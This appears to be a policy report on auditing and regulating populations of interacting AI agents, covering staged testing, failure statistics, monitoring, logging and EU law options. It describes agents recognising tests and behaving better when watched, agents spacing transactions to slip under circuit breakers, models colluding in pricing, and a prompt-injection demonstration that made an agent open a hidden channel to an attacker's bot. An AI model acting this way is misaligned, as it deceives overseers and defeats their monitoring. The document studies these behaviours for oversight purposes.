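Ecological risk assessment is less useful as a model for predicting the effects of AI agents, because chemicals do not adapt as agents can. A pesticide cannot recognise a test, and its effect on a water flea does not depend on what neighbouring fleas are exposed to. An agent may behave differently when it detects a test, and may change its strategy once other agents change theirs. Pests do evolve resistance, but this takes generations, while a provider can change an agent's instructions in an afternoon.

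Agents also multiply more easily. A manufacturer has to produce every litre of a pesticide, so sales figures give regulators a rough idea of the total. An operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes without buying anything that a regulator could count. In this respect agents are more like introduced species, which EPA treats separately because they reproduce, interact with other organisms and evolve. EPA warns that assessors cannot always put reliable numbers on the risks from these species. When American officials assessed a bark beetle that might arrive in logs from Chile, they had experts rate its chances of establishing itself as high, medium or low.

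Regulators have a great advantage with AI agents because providers can recall or repair many of them. A persistent pesticide may stay in the soil for years after a ban, and an introduced species often stays permanently. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw or correct it for every user within hours, although a bad correction would spread just as fast. If people have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the developer can publish a repair but cannot make them install it.

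## How could a population of agents be audited?

A population-level audit examines the joint behaviour of many agents controlled by different parties. The auditor has to decide what harm to prevent, which agents to include and what to measure. Testing can then move from simulation to limited real use, and monitoring has to continue while the agents are in service. The audit can find dangerous interactions and estimate how common they are, but it can't guarantee that none remain, because there are too many combinations to test and the agents keep changing.

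### Choosing the harm, the boundary and the signs

Suppose a health service runs a platform for booking clinic appointments, and patients can use any of 200 agent products from different companies. An auditor could look for urgent patients who wait more than two weeks because other patients' agents have taken the appointments. "Unfair access" would be too vague to audit, just as the EPA considers "ecological integrity" too vague to protect.

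The auditor should define the population by the shared resource, in this case the clinics' appointments, rather than by which agents message each other. The population would then include every agent that can book or cancel, the clinics' scheduling software, and any outside tool that many of the agents rely on. The auditor should also account for people who book by phone, since they want the same appointments.

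Agents can also communicate outside the boundary. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security researchers Zenity Labs, who planted instructions that made an agent open a new chat channel and answer messages there from an attacker's bot. An auditor who recorded only the official channel would have missed that conversation.

Waiting times for urgent patients are the most direct measure, but they rise only after the harm has begun. Earlier signs might include the number of requests per completed booking, or the share of cancellations that fall within the same minute. Each measure needs a baseline, because without one the auditor might blame the agents for a rise in waiting times caused by a flu outbreak. Reid and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, suggest comparing a group of agents with a single agent, a human team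 or the group's own past performance.

### Testing in stages

The 2025 report recommends four stages of testing, each of which exposes people to a little more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What happens | On the booking platform |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Agents face simplified problems in an artificial environment | Ten agents compete for 20 invented appointments |
| Sandbox | Agents work under realistic conditions but cannot affect the outside world | Agents use a full copy of the booking system with invented patients |
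| Pilot | A small real deployment runs with extra safeguards and human supervision | One clinic accepts bookings from agents, and staff check the cancellations |
| Monitored deployment | The system runs at full scale while people watch for known and unknown failures | All clinics take part |

Each stage tests the predictions of the one before. If the sandbox suggests that 2% of urgent patients will wait too long and the pilot finds 6%, the auditor should find out why before the platform opens to everyone. But the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear once staff stop checking.

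Reid and colleagues wrote this procedure for an organisation that controls all its agents. An auditor of a population has to obtain the other agents, and can do so in several ways.

One option is to run each new agent against a *fixed panel* of partner agents. The panel might have ten members, including popular products that use different models, an agent that replies slowly and one that books appointments it doesn't need. The auditor would also pair the new agent with copies of itself, because the pricing experiments found that some models collude with themselves much more than others do. A new product would then need 11 pairings instead of more than 200, and every product would face the same test. The auditor should also run larger groups and vary their size. In the earlier example of retailers' agents, three of them were stable, but adding a fourth identical one made the orders grow without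 limit.

Developers could tune their agents to do well against a known panel, so the auditor would have to keep some members secret and replace them from time to time. The auditor also needs to check the panel. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of auditors who use AI agents in their work, recommends recording the version of every auditing agent and re-evaluating it periodically. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a change in the panel for a change in the agents being audited.

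A *shared test environment* avoids the need for stand-ins. Reid and colleagues propose in their 2026 report that a platform's rules could require companies to enter their agents in joint tests, with the results going to all participants. Each company could keep its agent on its own servers and connect it to the test, so that rivals would see what the agent did but not its instructions. But if a seller's agent accepts any offer above €80, competitors would learn that figure from a few hundred test negotiations. Detailed results could even help sellers coordinate their prices, so an independent operator should probably run the tests and share only totals. Nugteren wants European standards to include tests with several providers, but only after practical pilots.

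The auditor can also build a *simulated population*, as central banks are doing in *Project Logos* (2026), and test it under conditions that would be dangerous in real life. For example, the auditor could remove half the appointments, delay data from the booking system, or make one agent malfunction. These tests are better at finding rare disasters than thousands of runs under normal conditions. The agents should have the same instructions and tools as in real use, since adding a tool or rewording an instruction can change how the whole group behaves.

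Changing one condition at a time can also reveal the cause of a joint effect. Pierucci and colleagues studied herding in a simulated news feed modelled on Moltbook. Agents chose which of 48 items to endorse, while the researchers shuffled the order for each visit and either showed or hid earlier endorsements. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few positions. Visible endorsements affected choices only among those items, and many endorsements had no more effect than a few. Agents that all saw the same ranking would therefore tend to pick the same items. Shuffling the order for each agent would probably reduce this herding, while hiding the endorsements would have little effect.

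### How much a clean result is worth

No auditor can test every combination. With 200 products, there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. At 3,000 runs per combination, testing the pairs would take almost 60 million runs, and testing the groups of three would take almost 4 billion.

A random sample can still show whether harmful combinations are common. If 1% of the groups of three were harmful, a sample of 300 groups would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful group. If only one group in the 1.3 million were harmful, the sample would almost certainly miss it. It makes sense to test more heavily the combinations that occur most often in real use, because a failure there would affect more people.

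Even for a single combination of agents, passing every test doesn't rule out failures. Suppose an auditor runs a test 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. On a platform with a million interactions a day, that rate could still mean up to about 1,000 failures a day.

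The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, an auditor might set up 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times. Runs within a scenario share the same partners and starting conditions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If *N* runs fall into groups of *m*, with correlation *ρ* between runs in the same group, they are worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275, and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.1%.

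| Test with no failures | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 scenarios, 10 runs each | 3,000 | 1,580 | 0.2% |
| 30 scenarios, 100 runs each | 3,000 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 30 scenarios, 1,000 runs each | 30,000 | 297 | 1.0% |

Running the same 30 scenarios ten times as often would hardly improve the result, but spreading the original 3,000 runs over 300 scenarios would improve it more than fivefold. A certificate that gives only the number of runs could therefore be very misleading. A test without failures also can't show whether failures cluster, so the auditor has to estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as near misses.

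### Whether the result holds outside the test

All these figures describe the failure rate in the test. The rate in real use may differ because, according to Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, simulations often give agents fewer tools, tidier information and less time to adapt to one another. Adding detail to make a simulation more realistic doesn't fully solve the problem, because it also adds settings that someone must match to the real system.

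The report suggests multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of five, a rate of 0.2% in simulation would become an estimate of 1% in use. Pesticide regulators use safety factors similarly, but can check theirs against decades of field studies. Auditors of agents don't yet have such a record, so choosing between a factor of two and one of 20 would be largely a guess.

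Simulating AI agents has an advantage over simulating people or insects, since the auditor can run the actual agent instead of a model of it. But the simulated surroundings and other agents may be unrealistic. Pierucci and colleagues consider validation the central difficulty for this kind of research, and argue that a simulation should match reality in the ways that matter for the question, such as timing, tipping points and the response to a change. A simulation of a booking platform might predict the average wait correctly but be wrong about what happens when a clinic closes. The auditor could test this by recording the simulation's prediction before a planned closure and comparing it with what happens.

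Updates also make the audit's results out of date. If each of the 200 products changes every 60 days on average, more than three change each day. An update to one product affects 199 pairs and 19,701 groups of three. If half the products share a model, an update to that model affects three quarters of all pairs. The auditor can't retest every combination, just as it couldn't test them all initially, so it has to decide which updates matter most.

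It would help to keep two panels, one fixed and one updated to match the current market. A different result against the fixed panel would mean that the tested agent had changed, while a different result against only the updated panel would suggest that its surroundings had changed. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report similarly recommends measuring an agent against its own baseline and updating the test environment. Keeping the fixed panel would depend on model companies continuing to offer old versions.

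A more awkward problem is that an agent may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of the 3,000 independent runs and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the auditor can conclude only that its failure rate in that case is below 1%, rather than below 0.1%. If it recognises every run, a clean result provides no evidence about its unobserved behaviour. Copies of the same model would probably notice the same clues, so a whole simulated population could behave better than usual at once.

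To check whether an agent behaves differently when tested, auditors can tell it in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that nobody is monitoring it, keeping everything else the same. A difference in behaviour is a bad sign. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the agent may disbelieve both statements. A failure in a test is informative either way. Reid and colleagues point out that one example proves an agent can do something, but no test can prove that an agent with a reason to hide an ability lacks it. The more often agents recognise tests, the more auditors have to rely on what agents do in real use.

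### Monitoring agents in use

Live monitoring can measure how concentrated the population is, how closely its members' behaviour is correlated, and how they pass tasks to one another.

*Concentration* can be high even when there are many products. Suppose the 200 booking agents run on four models, which handle 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of requests. Squaring these shares and adding them up gives 0.365, which is the chance that two randomly chosen requests go to the same model. The population is about as concentrated as one with 2.7 equally popular models. An auditor would miss this by counting products, so the platform needs to know which model each agent uses.

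*Correlated behaviour* is easier to see in totals than in pairs of agents, as with the 1,000 agents that each withdrew from a market on 1% of days. Suppose 1,000 booking agents cancel appointments at the same rate. If the daily total had a standard deviation of 10, instead of the 3 expected from independent agents, the average correlation between pairs of agents would be about 0.009. The extra variation might come from school holidays rather than a shared model, so the auditor should compare it with the variation in cancellations by people. Only stress tests have a chance of finding a trigger that has never occurred, because it leaves no trace in the totals.

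*Chains of delegation* form when one agent passes a task to another, which may pass part of it to a third. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording who made each request, who received it, what permission they used, when it happened and how it ended. Each record also carries one reference number for the whole job and another for the previous step, so an auditor can reconstruct the chain. The auditor might then find that all 200 products pass their bookings to the same two scheduling services, or that agents are passing a task around in a circle.

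The platform then has to decide in advance what will trigger action. Too many alarms would be useless. If it checks 100 measures every hour and each gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time, staff will get more than two false alarms a day. Citigroup's staff failed to act on 284 alerts in the 2022 crash. It would be sensible to investigate mild signs, slow the agents down in response to stronger ones, and stop them automatically only in response to measures close to the harm itself. Even if the booking platform stops its agents, urgent patients should still be able to book through a person.

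If limits are published, agents may adjust their behaviour to stay just below them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that advanced agents will do this, for example by spacing out their transactions to avoid triggering a circuit breaker, and recommends limits that change and are hidden from participants. But a provider can't easily design an agent to respect a secret limit, or challenge a suspension without knowing the reason for it. The platform could publish the kinds of behaviour it measures but keep the exact limits secret, as some European trading venues do with their circuit breakers.

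### Identifiers, logs and access to them

All this monitoring requires the auditor to know which agent did what. In 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed infrastructure for this, including verifiable identities for agents, a separate identifier for each running copy and activity logs that an investigator can check. Building on their work, Nugteren recommends that the EU support common standards for identifiers and for logs that span several providers.

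An identifier alone may show only that some agent was involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues for registration that also links the agent to a legally responsible person or company and to the documents that define its authority. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will record that a system exists and who provides it, but it will not connect an action to that record. It will also leave out most agents because they have no high-risk use.

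A platform can issue identifiers to the agents it admits. On the open internet, technical standards for identifiers exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted body to issue them. Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult because there is no reliable way to notify everyone who might check it. Identifiers that expire quickly would reduce this problem, but they suit short tasks better than agents that run for months.

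The auditor then has to join the logs of different companies. Suppose one company's log records that its agent sent request 81 at 10:02:03, and another's records that its agent received task 5567 at 10:02:05. If thousands of requests arrived in those two seconds, the auditor can't tell whether the two entries describe the same request. A common reference number would let the auditor match them, but the companies would also have to agree on what the entries mean, because "deadline" might be when a reply is due in one system and the time of the appointment in another.

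*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a log designed for agents from different organisations. Each entry records the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time and the tool. It also contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the details sent to the tool, in place of the details themselves. Anyone who later receives the details can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. To protect the record against later tampering, the entries form a chain that breaks if anyone changes an entry or deletes one from the middle. A company could still write a false entry, but comparing its entries with those of the other company involved in the request would catch some of these.

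An auditor also needs a legal right to see the logs. A platform can make access to them a condition of joining, but no such agreement covers unrelated parties' agents on the open internet, and the AI Act doesn't give a provider the right to see its competitors' records.

Joining logs makes them more revealing. On the booking platform, they would show who had tried to see a psychiatrist or a cancer specialist, and removing the names might not be enough if the times and places identified a patient. Logs also contain trade secrets, such as a company's instructions or the order in which its agent tries different clinics. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes something like an aircraft's flight recorder that would capture the sequence of decisions without exposing how a company's software makes them. Banks have tried a similar approach to fraud. In a 2025 trial led by the payments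 network Swift, 13 banks improved their detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data.

Routine monitoring could therefore use totals and hashes, with the full records staying at each company until an investigator has a specific reason to open them. Companies would have to keep those records long enough for investigators to use them, because a hash is useless once the original is gone. Investigators are also less likely to find the cause of a failure without the full records.

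### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Nugteren's figures on how rarely AI models trace a failure correctly come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which used the logs of 184 failures. The researchers looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Giving the model the whole log worked best for finding the agent that made this error (53.5% correct), while going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step where it occurred (14.2%). In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all the methods scored close to 0% on finding the step.

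Results have improved since. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) first identifies which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information correctly, passed on an existing error, repaired it or introduced a new one. A model uses these findings and the whole log to choose the decisive error. The table compares results on the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, when the model wasn't given the task's correct answer.

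| Method | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step | Automatically built teams: agent | Automatically built teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods for each figure | 53% | 9% | 51% | 17% |
| Model used by Guo and colleagues, given only the whole log | 50% | 24% | 64% | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues' full method | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step came with the change of model, before Guo and colleagues added their extra checks. The full method costs an estimated $1.90 for 1,228 failures, whereas Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error spreads and then ask a model whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. They report improving on earlier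 methods by 3 to 4 percentage points in finding the step. But even the best method in the table misses the responsible agent in a third of cases, which is far too often to decide who should pay for the damage.

Complete logs help investigators trace a failure to its source. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with full records of what each agent received and produced. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, their method identified the agent responsible in 66% of cases and the step responsible in 30%. Without the agents' inputs, these figures fell to 56% and 19%. Rerunning the system to test possible causes raised the accuracy for the step to 33%. An investigator can rerun a single configuration if its owner cooperates, but rerunning a population requires every company involved to supply the version that was in use at the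 time.

These studies all concern agents working on one task for one operator. In a population, there may be no decisive error. When 1,000 agents withdraw from a market on a shared trigger, correcting any one of them leaves 999 and the market still fails, so none of them caused the failure by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Other failures have several possible decisive errors. When the two hospitals' agents left disabled applicants without interviews, changing either hiring agent or the booking agent could have prevented at least some of the harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that even failures within one team often have more than one valid explanation, and that researchers should stop grading models against a single answer.

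An investigator of a population would therefore have to change whole groups of agents in a simulation, for example by giving half of them a different trigger, and see whether the failure disappears. Existing methods can still help choose which groups to change. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were unreliable on individual failures but correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across all the hand-built team's failures. An auditor with thousands of incidents could use such a count to choose which agents to test again, without settling which agent caused each failure.

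## What could regulators require, and of whom?

Regulators could put new duties on the companies that provide agents, on the marketplaces where agents meet, or on the developers of the models that most agents use. They could also set up an authority to supervise a population of agents directly. These parties see and control different things, so each option would catch only some failures.

| Option | Who carries the duty | Evidence due | Power that follows |
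|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval with interaction testing | The provider of each agent | Results of tests with other agents | Refuse or withdraw approval of one agent |
| Approval of a configuration | The company that links the agents | Tests of the whole configuration and of likely changes to it | Refuse approval, or list the changes that need a new one |
| Duties on meeting places | Marketplaces, payment networks and protocol operators | Records of which agent did what, and totals | Reject, slow down or exclude agents |
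| Extra duties above a threshold of use | The most widely used agents and models | Figures on use, tests at full scale, shutdown plans | Impose stricter limits on those few companies |
| A population supervisor | A public authority, with every company obliged to supply data | Data from all companies, and stress tests | Limit or halt many agents at once |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals interfere with one another. In conflict, agents have goals that clash. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that harm others.

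### Approving each agent after interaction tests

Nugteren makes nine recommendations for applying the AI Act to interacting agents. One would have the European Commission require interaction testing for high-risk systems and general-purpose models that will foreseeably meet other companies' agents. Providers would also have to document how their agents behave when they compete or cooperate, and say so if they had not tested this. Customers would get templates for stating what they need, so a clinic could require a booking agent to identify itself and keep logs.

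Nugteren would divide the work according to what each company can see. Model developers would report known tendencies, while the companies that build and use an agent would test it in its actual setting. Providers may object that they can't answer for agents run by others, but each would answer only for its own agent's responses, such as a hiring agent withdrawing invitations when a booking agent replies slowly.

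Such tests could catch many cases of conflict and miscoordination, but they would miss failures that depend on how many similar agents are in use, unless they also varied that number. CERNAI (2026), a research group at the University of Pavia, argues that more careful testing cannot fix risk assessment for general-purpose agents, because assessors need a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses and known probabilities of harm, and these agents provide none of them. The argument is weaker for agents with a narrow job. For example, a provider can restrict a shopping agent to purchases under €500 on approved sites, which gives assessors something definite to test.

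Testing also favours established companies. If a round of tests costs €200,000, a newcomer with 10,000 customers pays €20 per customer and a company with 10 million pays 2 cents. A newcomer's agent might also fail because the established agents on the test panel refuse to deal with it. Regulators could reduce the first problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue, and the second by judging what the new agent did rather than whether it closed a deal.

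A common test may also make agents more alike. Suppose the panel always includes a partner that replies after 30 seconds. Providers might all set their agents to give up after 31 seconds, and the agents would all give up at once when a real system slowed down. The German solar inverters failed similarly because they all followed the same rule. Testers could vary the delay and check how similar the passing agents are. *Algorithmic Convergence and Systemic Stability*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, calls for this kind of monitoring because the next systemic shock may come from systems that have become too similar.

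This option fits current EU law for high-risk systems, where technical standards could specify the tests, but most agents are not high-risk. Nugteren, citing The Future Society's 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*, argues that agents' autonomy, tool use and coordination may justify adding some of them to the high-risk list. Yousefi and colleagues would classify any sufficiently autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent acts unprompted and which tools it can use, since searching the web is less dangerous than moving money.

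Nugteren suggests the Commission could make this change itself under Article 7 of the Act. However, that article only lets it add uses within the eight areas Annex III already covers. A rule for autonomous agents in every field would probably need new legislation.

### Approving whole configurations

Regulators could require the company that links the agents to show that they work safely together. Bajaj and colleagues found that their simulated loan panel approved very different numbers of applicants depending on which agent spoke first. They want owners to disclose how their agents are connected and to show, before deployment, that results stay stable when the agents speak in a different order or their decisions are combined differently.

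Four agents can speak in 24 orders, but eight can speak in 40,320, so an assessor of a larger configuration would have to test a sample. It is also debatable whether a lender that will only use one order should have to prove that the others are safe. Bajaj and colleagues consider a model unsafe to deploy if it passes in one arrangement but fails in another, which seems too strict if the owner fixes the arrangement and needs a new approval to change it.

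Testing variations is still useful because it shows which changes matter. An approval could let the lender reword the consumer advocate's instructions freely, but require a new assessment if the risk manager moved to first place.

This option catches failures within one company's group of agents, such as when programming agents each leave a safety problem to another. It misses failures that come from outside agents. A company could also avoid the duty by buying a booking service from another firm instead of linking its own booking agent. Even an honest owner may lack information about the group's parts. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of the tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so owners must rely on contracts to get information from them.

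High-risk configurations require little new law because the Commission's draft guidelines already treat each one as a single system. But it is not always clear who the provider is.

### Duties on the places where agents meet

Marketplace operators can see agents from many companies and stop a transaction before it happens. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose three layers of oversight for these marketplaces. Automated overseers would enforce basic rules and flag unusual activity. A second automated layer could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions while it gathered data. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or serious cases. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also want agents to carry digital credentials that regulators could revoke. They suggest governments might even ban trade with unregistered agents.

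The automated layers could act fast enough to interrupt a feedback loop. But if the overseers run on the same model as the agents they watch, they may have the same blind spots. Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate channels for agents at existing online services. A clinic's booking site could then slow down every agent without slowing down patients who book for themselves.

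Payment networks and protocol operators can do less. A payment network can delay a purchase, but it usually sees only the seller and the amount, not the offers the agent rejected. The Linux Foundation hosts the project behind Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to exchange messages, but hosting the project doesn't let it see the messages. It could add a field to the protocol for the agent's identity, though it could not halt a surge of orders.

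These duties catch surges, fake identities and some collusion on one platform, but miss agents that contact each other by email or spread their activity over several sites. According to Reid and colleagues, an organisation whose agents operate on the open internet can either restrict them severely or let them deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards.

A marketplace operator that sells its own shopping agent could exclude rival agents and call it a safety measure. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* examines whether the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, would prevent companies from shutting out competing agents. The Act was not written with AI in mind, and there is little guidance on agents so far. Any rule requiring operators to exclude dangerous agents should therefore also require them to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

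Some of this is possible under existing law. Platforms can already set conditions for agents in their terms of service. Under the Digital Services Act, marketplaces must identify their sellers, and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks and pay for yearly independent audits. But the law's listed risks do not clearly include crowded booking systems or rising prices. General duties to monitor agents, especially for smaller marketplaces and payment networks, would need new legislation.

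### Extra duties for widely used agents and models

International regulators publish a yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the financial system. They select banks by their size, their links to other firms and how hard they would be to replace, and require them to hold extra capital. Regulators could select AI agents and models for a similar list by their share of transactions, the number of other agents that depend on them and how quickly customers could switch.

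Providers on the list would have to test what happens when a large share of the market uses their agent. They might also have to release updates gradually, starting with perhaps 5% of customers, and plan for a sudden shutdown. These duties would help against correlated behaviour. When Google replaced a preview model in the shopping experiment, the agent's preferences changed abruptly, and a gradual release would have limited the effect on sellers.

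Regulators would have to count models as well as agents, because 100 small agents that each fall below the threshold may all run on one model. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that laws aimed only at large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. For example, a small seller's agent that sabotages its rivals would escape the extra duties.

Staes-Polet's *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* presents The Future Society's view that model developers are particularly responsible because they have the most resources and expertise. Developers would map the general ways harm could arise, and system providers would work out more specific scenarios. But developers do not see everything their customers' agents do, let alone what agents on rival models do. Gardhouse's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* notes that the EU's code of practice for models acknowledges risks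 from interaction but does not specify whether model developers are responsible for them.

This option partly fits current law for models. The Commission can consider the number of users when it decides whether a model has systemic risk, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses have access to the model. A threshold for agents would need new legislation, including a definition of "agent", which the Act lacks.

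### A supervisor for the population

A supervisor could demand data from every company whose agents use a market, test how those agents respond to a shock, and set limits for all of them. It could then catch failures that no company can see in its own records. It would still miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and agents whose owners it could not find.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* proposes a programme similar to this option. It calls for standard agent identifiers, tests of interacting agents, continuous monitoring, and automatic measures that act at the speed of AI systems to contain harm. It would also use liability, insurance and public purchasing to reward safe behaviour. Nugteren's more modest proposals include rules for joint investigations and a specialist team in the AI Office. Gardhouse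 and colleagues suggest starting with the information authorities already collect under the Act and pooling it in the AI Office or another central body.

Better incident reports would help. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes each incident involves one system and one event. Like Nugteren, they want outsiders to be able to report incidents. They also want the guidance to cover interactions and harm that builds up over many events. For example, if agents delay care for 10,000 patients by a day each, each delay might not count as serious on its own. Guidance can clarify such cases, but it cannot extend the Act's definition of a serious incident.

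Staffing would be a serious obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom did not enforce the Act. The Office paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, a private organisation that tests AI models. A supervisor with similar staffing could study a few markets closely, but not every place where agents interact.

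A certificate for a whole population could also give false assurance, because the agents may change the day after the test. The supervisor could instead publish dated findings that state the conditions it tested, as central banks do. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university campus's energy or allocate water in one farming district. The AI Act already provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test systems under official supervision.

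The full option would need new legislation because the Act gives authorities no general power to collect data on a population or set a common limit. They can demand documents, and sometimes source code, for high-risk systems. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* reports that the computing society's European policy committee wants lawmakers to amend and add to the Act, and wants controls that work while AI systems are running.

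The nearest existing power is the *sector inquiry* in competition law, which lets the European Commission demand information from companies across an industry without suspecting any of them of breaking the law. But the Commission took two years to complete its inquiry into online shopping, and it cannot impose remedies unless it finds a breach. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes after such an inquiry even if no company has broken the law.

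### Shopping agents that push up prices

The field evidence on automated pricing is mostly about sellers. Besides the German petrol stations, Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention reports about large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. Buyers' agents could also push up prices, as a simple invented example shows.

Suppose a coffee machine costs €100. Four rival companies' agents each buy for 20% of customers, and the other 20% shop for themselves and will pay no more than €100. Every agent accepts a price up to 5% above last week's average, which seems sensible because it saves time. Sellers' software recognises agents and charges them the most they will accept.

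In the first week the agents pay €105, which raises the average to €104. In the second week they accept €109.20. If *s* is the share of customers who use such agents, the average price eventually settles at

100 × (1 − *s*) / (1 − 1.05*s*).

With all four agents, *s* is 0.8, the average settles at €125 and the agents pay about €131. With only one agent, *s* is 0.2, the average settles at about €101 and the agent pays about €106. An ordinary test of one agent would show that it never pays more than 5% above the going rate.

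| Option | What regulators or companies would find | Likely outcome | Present EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | A price of about €106 if the test has one agent product among human buyers, or €131 if copies of it serve 80% of buyers | A good test leads the provider to change the rule before sale | Shopping agents are not high-risk, so a duty needs new legislation |
| Approval of configurations | Nothing, because the four companies are rivals | The agents' price reaches €131 | The same, and there is no configuration to approve |
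| Duties on marketplaces | Agents pay more than people for the same machine | The operator can require a different rule, but a 10% commission earns it €13 on a sale to an agent instead of €10 | The operator may act under its own terms, but a duty would probably need new legislation |
| Extra duties above a threshold | All four agents if the threshold is 10% of customers, none if it is 25% | If regulators limit the tolerance to 1%, the agents' price settles at about €105 | Some duties exist for models, but a threshold for agents needs new legislation |
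| A population supervisor | All four rules and the share of customers they affect | One limit for all four, but the average has risen by 21% if the supervisor takes ten weeks | A sector inquiry could collect the data, but a general power to set the limit needs new legislation |

A regulator that approves agents individually can still detect the rise here, because copies of a single agent are enough to reproduce it. This works only if the test also includes sellers that adapt and runs the market for many weeks. If each agent used a different rule and the rise depended on the mixture, testing copies of one agent might not reveal it.

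A marketplace could solve the problem by giving agents the average price that human customers pay. The agents would then never accept more than €105. But this would stop working if nearly everyone used an agent, because too few humans would be making purchases to provide a reliable average.

### Is it fair to withdraw approval from a compliant agent?

Suppose three of the companies have sold their agents for a year and the agents' price has settled at about €113.50. A fourth company enters with the same rule, and the price climbs to €131. If the regulator withdraws the newcomer's approval, it protects the incumbents, whose agents behave the same way. If it withdraws all four approvals, it punishes companies for a rule that an assessor had accepted.

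Authorities can restrict or withdraw a product after it has been approved. The AI Act already lets them act against a compliant high-risk system that presents a risk, and EU regulators withdrew neonicotinoids from most farmland years after approving them. But withdrawal is often the wrong remedy when a harm depends on how many agents are in use. A common limit of 1% would treat all four shopping agents alike and let them stay on the market. Regulators could give the companies time to adjust and reserve temporary freezes for emergencies.

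Withdrawal may also achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and switched to another. If the new model follows the same rule, prices will keep rising.

### Could competition law, liability or sector regulators do better?

Nugteren suggests applying EU competition law to agents that behave like a cartel. The law bans agreements and coordinated practices between companies, so it would cover sellers whose agents agree on minimum prices in a private channel. But it allows companies to adapt independently to the market, which is all the four shopping agents do. Their providers have made no agreement, and each seller charges what an agent will pay.

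Liability would let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm if those precautions fail. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software. Courts will be able to consider a product's foreseeable interaction with other products when deciding whether it is defective. However, the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not overpayment for a coffee machine, and a customer who has lost €31 is also unlikely to sue.

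Dividing the bill among the four companies is also difficult. If any one of them left the market and its customers shopped for themselves, the price that the other agents pay would fall by about €18. Charging each company that €18 per sale would collect €71 in total, more than twice what the customer overpaid. If each company instead paid only for the €6 rise that its agent would have caused alone, the total would be €25, leaving €6 of the overpayment uncovered.

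AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists how to divide liability among users, developers and intermediaries as an open question. Tomašev and colleagues would treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, rather like a corporation. That could work for a configuration, because its owner can pay, but rival shopping agents don't form an organisation or share funds.

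Insurers could encourage safer design by charging more for riskier agents. But they rely on most customers not making a claim at the same time, and a flaw in a shared model could produce thousands of claims at once. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that the insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were already trying to exclude systemic AI risks from their cover.

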